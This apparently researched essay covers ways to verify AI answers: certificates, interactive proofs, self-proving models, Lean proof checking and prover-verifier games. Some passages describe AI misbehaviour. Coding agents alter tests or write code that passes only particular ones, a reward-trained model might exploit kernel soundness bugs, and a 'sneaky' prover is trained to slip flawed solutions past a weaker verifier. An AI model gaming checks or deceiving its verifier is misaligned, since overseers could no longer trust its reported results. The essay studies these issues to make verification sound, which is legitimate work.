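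Mathematicians call 2 and −7 Bézout coefficients. The usual way to find them is Euclid's algorithm, which divides one number by the other, then keeps dividing by the remainders. This takes four divisions for 212 and 60, but around 2,000 for a typical pair of 1,000-digit numbers. The checker needs two divisions, two multiplications and an addition in either case.

The coefficients prove the answer, and anyone with a calculator can check them. They don't show what influenced the model. It might have guessed 4 and worked out the coefficients afterwards, but that doesn't matter to a reader who only wants the divisor.

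### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 a certificate of this kind settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, describes how the map stretches space near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is invertible, so no two points share an output, however far apart.

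Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on X after finding it with the company's model Fable 5. With $u=1+xy$, the map is

$$F(x,y,z)=\big(u^3z+y^2u(4+3xy),\;\; y+3xu^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big).$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same output, $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. A reader can confirm the shared output by substitution. At the second point $u$ is $-\tfrac12$, so the first formula gives $-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14$. Checking the determinant takes longer but needs only routine algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the map with a proof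 assistant, a program that verifies formal proofs.

Finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that because the map has degree seven, its determinant could have had degree 18. About 1,300 coefficients had to cancel to leave a constant, but three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map.

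The certificate proves that the conjecture is false but doesn't show why the map works, which Tao wrote his post to explain. He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs have the same product. Those pairs correspond to the points that share an output.

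A single map could refute the conjecture, but proving it would require a general argument because the conjecture covers infinitely many maps. It is still open for maps of two variables.

### Certificates, interaction and soundness

For yes-or-no questions, computer scientists define certificates as follows. Let $L$ be the set of inputs $x$ for which the answer is yes. These questions belong to the class NP if there is an efficient checking program $V$ and a polynomial $q$ such that

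$$x\in L\iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w|\le q(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,w)=1.$$

The certificate is $w$, and the condition on its length $|w|$ keeps it short enough to read.

Some answers have no known certificate of this kind. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of comparing two graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. If the graphs have the same structure, a list matching the points of one to those of the other proves it. If their structures differ, nobody knows a short certificate that works for every pair.

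A prover can convince a verifier that two graphs have different structures by answering a series of questions. Each time, the verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles the names of its points and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the structures differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled graph could have come from either, so the prover can only guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is $(1/2)^{20}$, or about one in a million. The method works only if the prover can't see the verifier's random choices.

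This is an interactive proof. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, adapt the standard definition to models. Let $F^*(x)$ be the correct answer to question $x$, and let $\langle V,P\rangle(x,y)$ be the verdict of verifier $V$ after prover $P$ has argued for answer $y$. The verifier must meet two conditions:

$$\textbf{Completeness:}\quad \exists P^*\ \forall x:\ \Pr\big[\langle V,P^*\rangle(x,F^*(x))\text{ accepts}\big]=1.$$

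$$\textbf{Soundness:}\quad \forall P\ \forall x\ \forall y\neq F^*(x):\ \Pr\big[\langle V,P\rangle(x,y)\text{ accepts}\big]\le s.$$

Completeness requires that some honest prover $P^*$ can always get a correct answer accepted. Soundness requires that no prover can get a wrong answer accepted with probability above $s$, the soundness error. This includes provers that know exactly how the verifier works and have unlimited computing power. For the divisor checker, $s$ is zero, and for 20 rounds of the graph test, it is about one in a million.

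The verifier should also need less computation than the honest prover, or it could work out the answer itself. Paradise (2026), in the MIT lecture *Self-Proving Models*, recalls a result from around 1990 that an efficient verifier exists for every claim a computer can decide with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. But the theorem allows the prover unlimited time, which no real model has. In a doubly efficient proof, the honest prover must also run in polynomial time. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) distinguishes such proofs from interactive arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Much of practical cryptography is likewise secure only against adversaries with limited computing power.

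### Training a model to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues call a model self-proving if it usually gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is right. People write the verifier by hand and prove its soundness, unlike the learned verifiers that some other researchers train. If questions come from a distribution $\mu$, the model's verifiability is

$$\mathrm{ver}(\theta)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim P_\theta(x)}\big[\langle V,P_\theta\rangle(x,y)\text{ accepts}\big],$$

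where $P_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. A model is β-self-proving if this probability is at least β.

Developers can train such a model by transcript learning, in which it imitates conversations that the verifier accepted. Each example contains a question, the right answer and a valid proof. For greatest common divisors, Euclid's algorithm can produce as many examples as the developers want. When proofs are hard to find, developers can sometimes choose the proof first and construct a question to match. Amit and colleagues acknowledge the risk that the model will learn patterns specific to the program that constructed the questions.

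The other method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, doesn't need examples of proofs. The model writes its own answer and proof, the verifier gives its verdict, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. The average update points in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{ver}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[A\cdot\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a_t\mid\text{everything before } a_t)\Big],$$

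where $A$ is 1 if the verifier accepted and 0 if not, and $a_t$ is the $t$-th token the model wrote. Rejected attempts contribute nothing, so a model that never succeeds can't improve. Developers can get round this by starting with transcript learning.

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on a small language model with 6.3 million parameters. The model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and supply Bézout coefficients. The table shows results for 1,000 new pairs.

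| Training | Correct divisor | Correct divisor with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

(The paper's running text gives 79.3% for the model trained with verifier feedback.)

After plain transcript learning, the model could prove far fewer answers than it got right, probably because there are shortcuts for finding divisors but not for finding the coefficients. The model read and wrote numbers in base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, so the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by any of those primes, much as a final 0 shows that a number in base 10 is divisible by 10.

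Verifier feedback helped, but a single run took over a month on one graphics processor. Adding the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training examples was much more efficient. The models also proved answers for pairs of numbers that needed more steps than the examples included, so they did more than copy those steps.

The model wrote the divisor before the coefficients, so its proofs played no part in producing the divisor. A valid proof still shows that the divisor is correct.

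Amit and colleagues regard training language models with verifiable rewards, now a widespread practice, as an implementation of their second method. But the program that assigns the rewards often compares the model's answer with a stored correct one. A user with a new question has no stored answer, so they can't run the same check.

### Average success and the guarantee for each answer

A high rate of accepted proofs implies a high rate of correct answers. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so

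$$\beta\le\Pr[\text{accepted}]=\Pr[\text{accepted and correct}]+\Pr[\text{accepted and wrong}].$$

The first term on the right can't exceed the probability that the answer is correct. Soundness limits the second to at most $s$, since a wrong answer has at most that chance of acceptance. It follows that

$$\Pr[\text{correct}]\ge\beta-s.$$

For the best self-proving model in the table, β was about 0.96 on the test pairs and $s$ is zero, so at least 96% of its answers must have been right. The actual share was 98.6%. The 2.6-point difference comes from correct answers with invalid coefficients. A rejection therefore doesn't prove an answer wrong, and the user can ask the model to try again.

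β is an average over a particular kind of question, just as 90% accuracy is an average over a hospital's past patients. If someone gives the model 20-digit numbers, it may fail to prove almost anything. The soundness guarantee doesn't change, because it holds for every question, every answer and every model. The checker will still reject every wrong divisor.

Even a small soundness error $s$ can leave most accepted answers wrong if the model is rarely right. Suppose $s$ is 1% and a model answers only 100 of 100,000 questions correctly, and proves all 100 of those answers. The verifier may also accept 999 of the 99,900 wrong answers, so over 90% of the accepted answers could be wrong. Repeating the test with fresh random choices reduces the error. After three independent rounds, the soundness error is one in a million, and the expected number of accepted wrong answers falls to about 0.1.

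### How often current models can convince a verifier

Shu and colleagues tested ten leading models with Merlin-Bench, a set of 100 tasks in which a model must convince a verifier of a true claim. In 36 tasks the model submits a single certificate, in 40 it converses with the verifier over several rounds, and the other 24 use existing verification tools such as proof assistants. The chance of a false acceptance (the soundness error) is at most about one in eight million, so such errors barely affect the scores.

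Averaged over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 of the 100 tasks and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41. Sol passed 25 of the 36 certificate tasks and 21 of the 40 conversation tasks, while Terra passed about 20 and 9. Some failures had little to do with the mathematics. In one run of the conversation tasks, Sol found the right method in eight of the tasks it failed, and Terra in seven. Common problems included mishandling the protocol or the available tools.

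The scores come from tasks chosen to be hard. A task was included only if Sol could complete it within ten minutes when given the solution and at least one weaker model failed it. Each failure left a true claim unproved, so a user who accepted only proved answers would have rejected some correct answers but almost never accepted a false one.

### Questions without a sound verifier

All these guarantees depend on $F^*$, the definition of a correct answer, and on a verifier proved sound for that definition. Both are straightforward for divisors. For a diagnosis of heart disease, someone would have to define the disease precisely enough for a program, then find data that establish it beyond doubt. An image of a blocked artery might come close, but the program can't confirm from the file alone that the image is genuine or that it shows this patient. A forecast that a patient will survive for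 six months can't be confirmed until six months have passed.

Amit and colleagues extend their definitions to answers that are close enough to correct, but someone still has to specify how to measure closeness. A program can check parts of a medical answer. For instance, it can confirm that a dose follows from the patient's weight and a stated formula, but not that the drug will help.

A model's average performance can sometimes be certified even when its individual answers can't. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes certificates that a developer publishes with a trained model. A hospital, for example, can use a small sample of its own patients to check that the result is statistically valid for them, even if the developer used data from elsewhere. For learning algorithms that ask $k$ questions about the data, each depending on earlier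 results, the sample needed for learning grows roughly with $\sqrt{k}$, but the sample needed for checking grows only with $\log k$. For a million questions, $\sqrt{k}$ is 1,000 and $\log k$ is about 14, though the actual sample sizes also depend on constant factors. The check may fail if the hospital's patients differ too much from those in the developer's data, but it will rarely pass a result that isn't valid for them.

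*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a way for an auditor to check a model's claimed accuracy with help from its untrusted owner. Let $g$ be the gap between the error the auditor should tolerate in a claim and the error that should lead the auditor to reject it. The number of cases the auditor must evaluate grows with $1/g$, compared with $1/g^2$ without the owner's help. For a gap of 5 percentage points, that is 20 cases instead of 400, ignoring constant factors. The method can also handle some disagreement about the correct labels, which matters in medicine. If the owner's cardiologists and the auditor's disagree on 2% of cases, the gap must be more than 4 percentage points.

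Both methods certify averages, so the 34-year-old athlete's doctor would still face the reference class problem.

### Proving which model ran

Cryptographers can also prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. A company that sells access to a large model could save money by running a smaller one, and its customers would struggle to detect this from the text. To reassure them, the company can publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters, and attach a proof to each answer. In the notation above, $F^*(x)$ is now whatever the committed model outputs for $x$, so the proof certifies that output even if the diagnosis is wrong.

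Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved that runs of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with about 32 billion parameters, were computed correctly. Proving a run over 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, over 40 times as long as the run itself. The proof is about 135 megabytes and can be checked in 19 seconds on one processor core without access to the parameters. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as concurrent work, handles a model with 400 billion parameters and hides them from the verifier. Its proofs are about 19 megabytes, but by default each one covers only a single token.

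Both systems generate proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because the rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic depends on the order of the operations. In one test of Sable, this version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that companies don't serve such versions, and proposes checking random samples of the ordinary computation instead. This gives a weaker guarantee, because at the default settings a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Song also excludes the truth of outside information from the guarantee, so if the model looks up a blood test and gets the wrong patient's result, the proof is still valid.

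These proofs are most useful to someone who relies on a model's track record. If a hospital has tested the committed model and found it right 90% of the time, a proof shows that the doctor's answer came from that model and not from a cheaper substitute. Proofs could also help show what influenced an output. A company could run the committed model on the patient's record twice, changing only the brand of the recording machine, and prove that both outputs came from that model. If the diagnosis changed, the doctor would know that the brand had influenced it, even without access to the parameters.

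## Machine-checked proofs in mathematics and software

A single map was enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture, but most theorems need a general argument, and people checking a long argument can miss a gap. A proof assistant checks every step down to the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft.

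### What Lean checks

This is a small theorem in Lean, followed by its proof:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the formal statement that if two natural numbers, a and b, are each twice some number, then a + b is too. The last three lines prove it by taking the numbers k and m from the assumptions, using k + m for n, and leaving the remaining equation, 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), to `omega`, a program that searches for proofs in arithmetic.

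Lean users call programs like `omega` tactics. A tactic can be long, complicated and full of errors, because a small program called the kernel checks its output, a proof term that records the complete argument. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a function returns a whole number. If a tactic produces an incorrect proof term, the kernel rejects it. Bugs in tactics therefore don't threaten soundness, according to Lean's manual, and neither do mistakes by a language model that writes the proof.

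New proofs can cite Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, but formal proofs used to take a great deal of human work. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 language models became able to translate many published proofs into Lean on their own, a process researchers call autoformalization.

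### One theorem from claim to accepted proof

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a 199-page paper in which an internal model proves a theorem about the Riemann zeta function. The zeros of this function determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. The zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis puts them all on the centre line of that strip, at 1/2. Before this paper, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. The paper's claim about the zeta function is that

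$$\zeta(s)=0\ \Longrightarrow\ \operatorname{Re}(s)\le\tfrac78\qquad\text{for every complex number } s.$$

By symmetry, this clears an eighth of the strip on each side.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the theorem's formal statement in Lean is nine lines long. It uses the definition of the zeta function that was already in Mathlib, so readers don't have to trust a new one. OpenAI also published a Lean proof of the statement, and the paper links to a separate replication. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read the nine lines and rely on Mathlib and Lean's kernel, instead of reading 199 pages.

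Another paper in the release claims that no algorithm can decide, for each equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page argument depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If either is wrong, the argument has a gap, however carefully someone checks the 62 pages. A complete Lean proof would have to prove both results or list them as assumptions.

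### How much of the release came with Lean code

Published figures for OpenAI's release differ partly because some are counts of manuscripts and others are counts of problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports 722 preprints about 372 problems. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) refers to "all 372 of these papers", but 372 is the number of problems.

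Estimates of how much came with Lean code vary too. On October 10, Leech and colleagues gave 42%, counting only complete certificates, but their summary doesn't specify whether that is a share of the manuscripts (about 303) or of the problems (about 156). In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published on November 12, Kevin Buzzard, a formalization expert at Imperial College London, put the share at about 45% of the 722 papers, counting those with any Lean code. He also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, fewer than the 325 or so papers that 45% implies, perhaps because several papers can share one formalization. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, published on November 11, gave about a third of the results. The repository may also have changed between counts, since OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formalizations.

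OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours. Leech and colleagues report that 14 others needed repairs, which they call normal in frontier mathematics. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that formalization prevented errors. More than half of all the papers had no Lean code, and the three withdrawals may reflect a single mistake, since Buzzard attributes them to a sign error. OpenAI's notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warn that some of the unformalized results "could have issues".

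### Whether the formal statement matches the paper

A reader who hears that a result is "checked in Lean" may assume that Lean has checked the paper's main theorem. Buzzard explains that the kernel checks only the formal statement, so someone has to compare it with the paper. He illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns whole numbers greater than zero. Someone might write it in Lean as

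$$\forall\, a,b,c,n\in\mathbb{N}:\quad n\ge 3\ \Rightarrow\ a^n+b^n\ne c^n.$$

This looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would notice that mistake, because no proof exists. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is harder to notice. If someone meant to exclude zero but typed $a<0$ instead of $a>0$, the theorem would be true only because no natural number is below zero, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, about an earlier OpenAI release, calls a theorem with this kind of error "true and off target".

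The October release included Lean code for 290 theorems. Buzzard found that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, so it doesn't prove it either. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement in itself, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main result. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet done all the tests he recommends, although he had no reason to think they would fail.

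An expert can fairly easily compare a short formal statement with a paper, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The AI company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that they are right.

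This is reasonable evidence, because a classification that left out a real group would be false and therefore unprovable. It is weaker evidence against an extra entry, since every group could still be on a list that is too long.

Formalizing a whole textbook makes the problem worse, because every definition and theorem has to match the book. Quanta Magazine calls Meta's attempt to formalize 26 textbooks, published in May 2026, "riddled with errors".

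### Unfinished proofs and added axioms

Someone checking a formal proof has to read the statement and then run the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't confirm anything until he saw the code compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

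Code that compiles may still contain an unfinished proof. *The Math Is Haunted*, from overreacted, shows how an author can write `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then treats the statement as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. Lean warns about a `sorry` in the theorem itself, but the editor still shows two blue check marks for a theorem that relies on an earlier one with a missing proof.

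Lean's manual recommends checking for gaps in a proof with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Most ordinary mathematics needs no more than three standard axioms. Any other axiom on the list means the proof is unfinished, depends on an added assumption, or relies on Lean's compiler.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated the danger of relying on the compiler. The company's researchers found a bug in the way Lean extracts part of a text. If a program asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. The researchers used the definition to prove that the result was empty and the compiled code to prove that it wasn't. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they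 could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with blue check marks beside it. The kernel had not failed, and `#print axioms` revealed a fourth axiom, which allowed Lean to trust the compiled code. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

### Comparing a submission with a trusted statement

The manual distinguishes between honest authors, who may make mistakes, and malicious ones, who try to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For these it recommends a tool described in Lean's *Comparator*. The user writes the statement in a trusted challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the AI supplies a second file with the same statement and a real proof.

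Comparator builds the AI's file in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep hostile code from tampering with anything else. It then exports the proof and checks that the submitted statement and every definition it uses match those in the challenge file. Finally, it checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then runs the proof through the kernel. If the user has put the mis-stated version of Fermat's theorem in the challenge file, Comparator will check the proof against that version.

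Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in. For example, a user might ask for a statement $P$ and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if $P$ does, expecting $P$ to be "true" or "false". But a solver can define $P$ as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts this proof, although it doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. Comparator's developers therefore require an additional check, possibly by a person, for every such challenge.

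### Errors in the kernel

Comparator still depends on the kernel, and in July 2026 both accepted a false proof. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" with no `sorry` in it, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

De Moura explained the error in a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean lets users define new types of object in terms of other types. In some of these definitions, the kernel dropped a parameter that the data didn't use, without first checking whether it was valid. An author could hide an invalid expression in that parameter and derive a contradiction. Lean's ordinary interface caught such expressions, but a program could send the definition directly to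 the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example and reported it on July 28, 2026, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later. Lean's release notes from the same day confirm that the bug could be exploited even with Comparator.

The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda had an unrelated bug instead, and the proof exploited both. A second kernel still helps, because an attacker needs an error in each, but users have to keep both up to date. The kernels can also share a mistake. Lean's release notes of September 14, 2026 describe three more soundness problems, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted the false proof based on one of them.

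All three problems required deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician is unlikely to trigger them by accident. A model rewarded for every accepted proof is more of a concern, because it might find and use such input. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants have had soundness bugs. Once a kernel is corrected, anyone can use it to recheck old proofs.

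### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Andrew Wiles first presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it with help from his former student Richard Taylor. The published proof was 129 pages long. In August 2026, a team of AI agents running a version of Claude turned a simplified form of the argument into a complete Lean proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that this took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code, over five times the size of Mathlib.

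Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally suggested priorities to the agents, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The final proof uses 29,511 intermediate theorems and only the three standard axioms. It passed Comparator and nanoda, and the theorem matches the version in Mathlib. These checks took place in August, before the September kernel repairs, so rechecking the proof with the corrected kernels would be worthwhile.

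At one line per second, a person would need about 150 days without a break to read the code. But readers can trust the result without reading the intermediate theorems, because the agents couldn't have proved a false one, and the next step wouldn't have followed from one that was true but irrelevant. Only the final statement and the definitions it uses, which are short and familiar, have to match what people mean by Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents checked one another's statements before working on them and caught several false ones early, which saved effort but wasn't necessary for the proof to be valid.

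Much of the code is untidy. About 7% of the lines, excluding boilerplate, came from the agents' earlier failed attempts, and Anthropic acknowledges that the proof isn't yet in a form suitable for Mathlib. But Buzzard told Anthropic that such formalizations are now robust enough for others to build on. Mathematicians can use the theorem in another Lean proof even if nobody has read how the agents proved it.

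Some mathematicians find this kind of certainty unsatisfying. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that doing so is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. By this standard, most people who accept Wiles's published proof don't know it is right either, since they rely on the few experts who checked it. Trusting Lean's kernel, which anyone can inspect and run, may well be safer than relying on those experts.

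Friedman's objection is more convincing as an argument about what proofs are for. Aaronson expects mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them to do new things, some of practical value. A proof that only a computer has checked shows that a theorem is true but doesn't give people those ideas. Anthropic also thinks a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation people can understand, and it published a written walk-through of the Fermat proof.

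### Programs that come with proofs

Software developers usually test a program on a limited number of inputs. A proof can cover every possible input, but someone must first write a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) lists examples of software with such proofs, including the compiler CompCert and seL4, the core of an operating system. These projects took so much expert labour that most developers have never used the technique.

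Language models can now do much of that work. Yao gave them 423 specifications in Lean and asked for code with a proof that it met each specification. The model worked as an agent that could search Mathlib and revise its work over many rounds. With up to 50 model calls per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks. Yao also tried splitting the work among subagents that explored different approaches. The better of two designs solved a wider range of moderately difficult tasks with less text, but a single agent did better on the hardest ones. Yao concludes that researchers need harder tests based on modern code.

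The 95% measures whether the code met the specification, not whether the specification captured what a user wanted. Suppose a hospital wants a program that calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight $w$ in kilograms, with a maximum of 400 mg (the figures are invented). A developer might write the specification

$$0\le \mathrm{dose}(w)\le 400\quad\text{for every } w\ge 0.$$

A program that always returns 0 satisfies this, and a model could prove it in a line or two. A better specification is

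$$\mathrm{dose}(w)=\min(5w,\,400),$$

which gives a 60-kilogram patient 300 mg. But if another system sends her weight in pounds, the program receives 132 and returns 400 mg. The proof is still valid, because the specification covers the calculation but not where the number came from.

Coding agents can already appear to succeed without doing the task. Yao mentions agents that change the tests or write code that passes only particular ones. An agent that writes its own specification could similarly choose one that is easy to meet. The kernel would accept the proof, so the user would have to notice that the specification was too weak.

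A proof also covers only the part of a program that someone has verified. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities its researchers reported in cryptographic libraries made by CE Labs. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Even if that is true, people who install a library run all of it, including the parts without proofs.

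As models get better at writing proofs, people can spend more time checking specifications. They can try a specification on examples before anyone writes the program. For the 60-kilogram patient, it should allow 300 mg and rule out 0 mg. The hospital's first specification allows both, so this test would expose the flaw. The second passes despite its error with pounds, which people would miss unless someone thought to check the units.

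## Arguments written for a weaker judge

Lean's kernel rejects an invalid proof however persuasive it looks, but most answers have no such checker. If a model writes two pages arguing that a patient has heart disease, a doctor must judge the argument, or perhaps a smaller model screens it for her, and either can be fooled. Rewarding a model for convincing its judge could make this worse, because a convincing mistake would get the same reward as a correct answer. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to write arguments that a weaker judge can assess correctly, often by also training other models to deceive that judge.

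Legibility is how easily a limited reader or a smaller model can correctly judge whether a solution is right. A clear style isn't enough, since it can also make wrong solutions more believable.

### A game between a prover and a verifier

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues trained two neural networks together. The verifier earned a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover, a more powerful network, sent the verifier a message and earned a reward when the verifier answered "yes", whether or not that was correct. So the networks cooperated when the correct answer was yes and competed when it was no.

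In one example, a verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign, and the prover learned to send it coordinates. If the image had a plus sign, the coordinates pointed to it and the verifier accepted. If it had none, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected them. Verifiers trained with provers that always cooperated were easy to deceive.

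If the prover has to fix its strategy before the verifier does, its best choice is to send messages that contain no information, because the verifier could use any information to detect the "no" cases. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier instead commits first, before either network receives the question, every equilibrium is a complete and sound way of checking answers. Training may not reach an equilibrium, however.

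### Helpful and deceptive provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) adapted the game to language models. The prover wrote step-by-step solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller language model, the verifier, scored them. One model played both a helpful prover and a deceptive one (the paper calls it "sneaky"), depending on its prompt. The helpful prover had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept. The deceptive prover had to introduce a subtle flaw that changed the answer and still get the solution accepted.

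In each training round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trained against that verifier by reinforcement learning. Its new solutions were added to the verifier's training data, and the next round began with fresh copies of both models.

For each problem and role, the prover wrote a batch of solutions. Let $V'$ be a solution's score minus the batch average. The reward was

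$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

A correct solution fits the helpful role and a wrong one fits the deceptive role. With four solutions (the scores are invented), the rewards would be:

| Solution | $V'$ | Reward if helpful | Reward if deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
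| Correct | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Wrong | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −4 | −1 | −1 |

The reward above punishes a helpful prover for a correct but unconvincing solution. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the helpful and deceptive solutions remained easy to tell apart by style. A verifier can then do well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics, much as a predictor network can infer its answer from which commas a selector chooses. With the reward above, a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round but hardly better than chance in the last round.

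### Weaker forms of completeness and soundness

The soundness of a certificate checker covers every possible prover. Kirchner and colleagues define weaker conditions. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ gives the right answer to problem $x$ and 0 if not, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's verdict, from 0 to 1. A prover $\pi$ from a family of models $\mathcal{H}$ is checkable if

$$\textbf{Completeness:}\quad \forall x:\ c(x,\pi(x))=v(x,\pi(x))=1,$$

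$$\textbf{Soundness:}\quad \forall \pi'\in\mathcal{H}\ \forall x:\ c(x,\pi'(x))=0\ \Rightarrow\ v(x,\pi'(x))=0.$$

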